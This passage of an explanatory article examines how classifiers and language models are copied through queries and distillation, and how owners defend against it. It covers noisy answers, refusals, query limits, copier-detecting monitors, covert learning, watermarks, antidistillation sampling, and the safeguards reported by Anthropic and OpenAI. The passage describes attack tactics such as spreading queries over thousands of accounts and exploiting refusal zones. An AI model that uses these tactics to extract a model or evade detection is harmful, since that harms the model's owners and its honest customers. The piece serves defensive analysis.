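Chandrasekaran and colleagues confirmed the effect with their noise-tolerant learner, whose queries got wrong answers about half the time on average. For some queries the error rate was above one half, so a majority vote would have given the wrong label, and the copier can't know which queries those are.

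A much cruder method works better. The copier draws random inputs of length 1, evenly in all directions, then adds the ones labeled yes and subtracts the ones labeled no. The result points roughly in the direction of the target's weights. The unreliable answers have little effect because they occur near the boundary, where inputs are almost at right angles to the weights. Whichever label such an input gets, it adds almost nothing in the direction of the weights, and its contributions in other directions cancel out over many inputs.

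The number of queries this passive method needs grows in proportion to 1/ε<sup>2</sup>, where ε is the geometric error. Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed at most about 10,000 queries ($1 at Amazon's price) for an error of 0.1 and about 10 million ($1,000) for 0.001. The noise therefore makes a very precise copy expensive, but the $1 copy already has about 97% fidelity on inputs spread evenly in all directions.

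The passive method recovers the average of the classifiers the service draws from. The service is useful only if its answers mostly agree with that average, so it can't hide the average without becoming less accurate. Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that an owner may have to give up accuracy to prevent extraction.

### Refusing to answer

Some services refuse to classify a share of inputs and return "needs review" instead. Gaikwad compares refusing at random with refusing whenever the input is close to the boundary. Refusing near the boundary is the natural choice for a fraud filter, because someone who already knows the rule and wants to get just inside it can't get a confirmed acceptance. But it can be a poor defense against someone trying to learn the rule, because each refusal shows that the input is close to the boundary.

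Refusing inputs near the boundary can make the hidden interval from earlier much easier to find. The interval is 0.001 wide and takes up to 1,000 queries to find when every input gets an answer. If the service refuses every input within 0.05 of either edge, the refused zone is about 0.1 wide, so ten evenly spaced queries are enough to hit it. Bisection can then locate the zone's edges, and from them the interval.

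Gaikwad proves that, in general, the number of queries a copier needs grows like d log(1/ε) when the service refuses queries near the boundary, but can grow like d/ε when it refuses at random. Here d is the VC dimension and ε is the share of inputs on which surrogate and target disagree. Random refusal loses this advantage for linear classifiers with normally distributed inputs, where the two rules are equally weak up to a constant factor. Refusing 30% of queries at random then makes the copier send only about 1.4 times as many, and 30% of honest customers get no answer.

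### Prices and limits

A higher price per query does little to discourage someone who copies a classifier to avoid paying for it. If the copy takes q queries and the copier expects to need n predictions, copying costs q times the price and buying costs n times the price, so copying is cheaper at any price if n is larger than q. A higher price even makes copying more attractive, because the savings grow while the cost of training the surrogate stays the same. It does discourage a copier with a fixed budget, but 900 labels would cost only $90 at ten cents each, a thousand times Amazon's price.

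Query limits are more useful against methods that need millions of queries. With a limit of 10,000 queries a day, a copier would finish the 900-label extraction on the first day. The 20 million queries of data-free extraction would take five and a half years, and the 5.3 billion that recovered a small network's weights would take more than 1,400. The limit would also block any customer who sorts more than 10,000 emails a day. Copiers can get around a per-account limit by spreading their queries across many accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 used about 24,000 accounts and averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account.

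### Watching the queries

Instead of limiting everyone, an owner can look for accounts that behave like copiers. Diao and colleagues describe three systems for this:

- PRADA (2019) monitors the distribution of consecutive queries and raises an alarm when it differs from that of ordinary customers.
- QUEEN (2025) tracks how sensitive the queries are and starts altering the raw outputs once they pass a threshold.
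- D-ADD (2025) measures how unusual the distribution of each account's queries is.

Detection can take away the advantage of well-chosen queries, though it doesn't change what an answer reveals. If a detector reliably stopped everyone who constructs unusual inputs, someone copying a 64-feature linear classifier would have to learn from ordinary ones. By the leading terms given earlier, reaching an error of 0.001 would then take about 64,000 labels instead of 638, but those labels would still cost only $6.40.

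When copying is rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from a copier, and the detector catches all of these but also flags 0.1% of the others. Among a million requests, it correctly flags 100 and wrongly flags about 1,000, so about ten out of eleven alarms concern honest customers. This is tolerable if an alarm only triggers a closer check, but not if it closes the customer's account.

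There is also a theoretical limit to detecting extraction from queries. Ran Canetti and Ari Karchmer (2021), and Karchmer alone in later work, studied *covert learning*, in which no efficient observer can distinguish the learner's queries from harmless ones, yet the learner can still use the answers. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) states that such algorithms can extract hidden classifiers in ways that no owner can efficiently defend against by analysing only the distribution of the queries.

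This rules out a general guarantee, but useful detectors could still exist. The proofs assume that certain computations are hard, and they concern families of models for which covert learning algorithms exist. They don't cover defences that change the answers or use other information, such as who pays for an account.

### Marks of ownership

A watermark can help a classifier's owner prove that it was copied, though it doesn't prevent copying. The owner can secretly return arbitrary wrong labels for a few inputs and later check whether a suspected copy repeats them. The labels have to be arbitrary because two independent models often make the same natural mistakes.

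Suppose a ten-class service marks 50 of a copier's queries by answering them with wrong labels, and the copy learns half of those labels. If an independent model would match each wrong label with probability 0.1, its chance of matching at least 25 of the 50 is about one in a trillion. Honest customers also get a few wrong answers, and the owner needs access to the suspected copy to test it for the marked labels.

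The owner of a language model can spread a mark over the whole of the model's text. GINSEW, a 2023 method, adds a secret sine-wave signal to the way the model picks words. In 2024 Sander and colleagues showed that a student trained on marked text keeps a trace of the mark, which statistical tests can detect even if only a small part of the training text was marked. Diao and colleagues note that most of these methods change the distribution of the model's outputs, so customers receive slightly different text.

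### Making text harder to learn from

An owner has few ways to make a yes-or-no answer less useful for training without making it wrong, whereas several wordings of a page of text may serve the reader equally well. In 2025 Savani and colleagues used this freedom of wording in *antidistillation sampling*, which adds a bonus to the logits of tokens that would increase the loss of a small stand-in student model on the tasks a copier cares about.

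For example, suppose two tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.8, and so probabilities of 55% and 45%. Adding a bonus of 1 to the second token's logit changes these to 31% and 69%. A token with a logit of −5 remains very unlikely even with the bonus, so a small bonus doesn't turn the text into nonsense.

Readers may still notice the difference. On school mathematics problems, *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the method could make the reasoning switch to another language or contain malformed fragments, although the final answer was correct. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) also reports that text often becomes less natural as it becomes harder to distil. Testing only the final answers would miss these problems, so *The Distillation Game* (2026) had another language model rate whether a person could audit the reasoning, and checked its ratings against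 human ones for 30 texts.

Publishing a summary is simpler and more common, but *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) warns that a summary can introduce false statements and obscure key steps.

A defence's measured benefits may also shrink when the copier continues training. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual practice of testing a defence immediately after distillation. Some defences that looked effective then failed once the student had trained further by reinforcement learning. They conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if its outputs let a copier reconstruct even approximate reasoning. Similarly, in OpenAI's internal study, the advantage of the exact reasoning mostly disappeared after reinforcement learning.

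Diao and colleagues propose a defence that leaves the text's quality unchanged. Language models pick tokens partly at random, and the random numbers normally differ from one request to the next. In the simplest version of the defence, all accounts share one set of random numbers for their first request, another for their second, and so on. A customer with one account still gets independent answers drawn from the usual distribution.

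If the model has no prompt, K accounts that each send T requests all receive the same T answers, so the copier has T different examples instead of K × T. The bound on the gap between the student's training loss and its loss on new data then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT), which makes it about seven times larger with 50 accounts. The full version does the same for requests that are similar in meaning. The students performed worse in tests on image generation with 50 accounts, and in tests on mathematics and programming.

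The method is lossless only for people who use one account. A research group that pools answers from several accounts to measure how much the answers vary would get misleading results. The method also can't be applied to an ordinary classifier, which already gives every customer the same answer to the same query.

### Safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, gives the largest reported effect in actual use. The company estimates from "early evidence" that new methods cut the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. The measures mainly protect Claude's reasoning, the text the model writes before its answer.

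According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic limits the movement of reasoning data between accounts and uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts. It also acts against persistent abusers with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests, so their failed attempts are no longer free.

The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers is "10 to 100 times lower" than before, a fall of 90% to 99%. This measure is narrower than the headline suggests. It is Anthropic's own estimate of activity it attributes to distillers, and it excludes copying that the company fails to recognise and training on ordinary visible answers. It also doesn't measure how much worse the resulting student models are, and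 a student with a tenth of the data is not necessarily a tenth as good.

The remaining amount could still be large. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites Anthropic's September figure of more than 180 million messages collected by five Chinese firms in five months. A 90% cut would leave more than 18 million, slightly above the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February. Messages and reasoning tokens are different units, so the comparison is rough.

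Anthropic puts the classifier's false positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate is per request, the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 1,000 of every million honest requests, and customers may still be charged for them. The company also loses business, which Hindustan Times estimates at perhaps 5% to 7% of its revenue. Anthropic has said that the measures may not remain effective.

OpenAI reported an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had generated for an earlier prompt. They succeeded in 54.0% of attempts on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Both the model and the safeguards changed, so the improvement can't be credited to the safeguards alone. The test measures how often an attempt succeeds, while Anthropic's estimate concerns how much data copiers obtain in practice.
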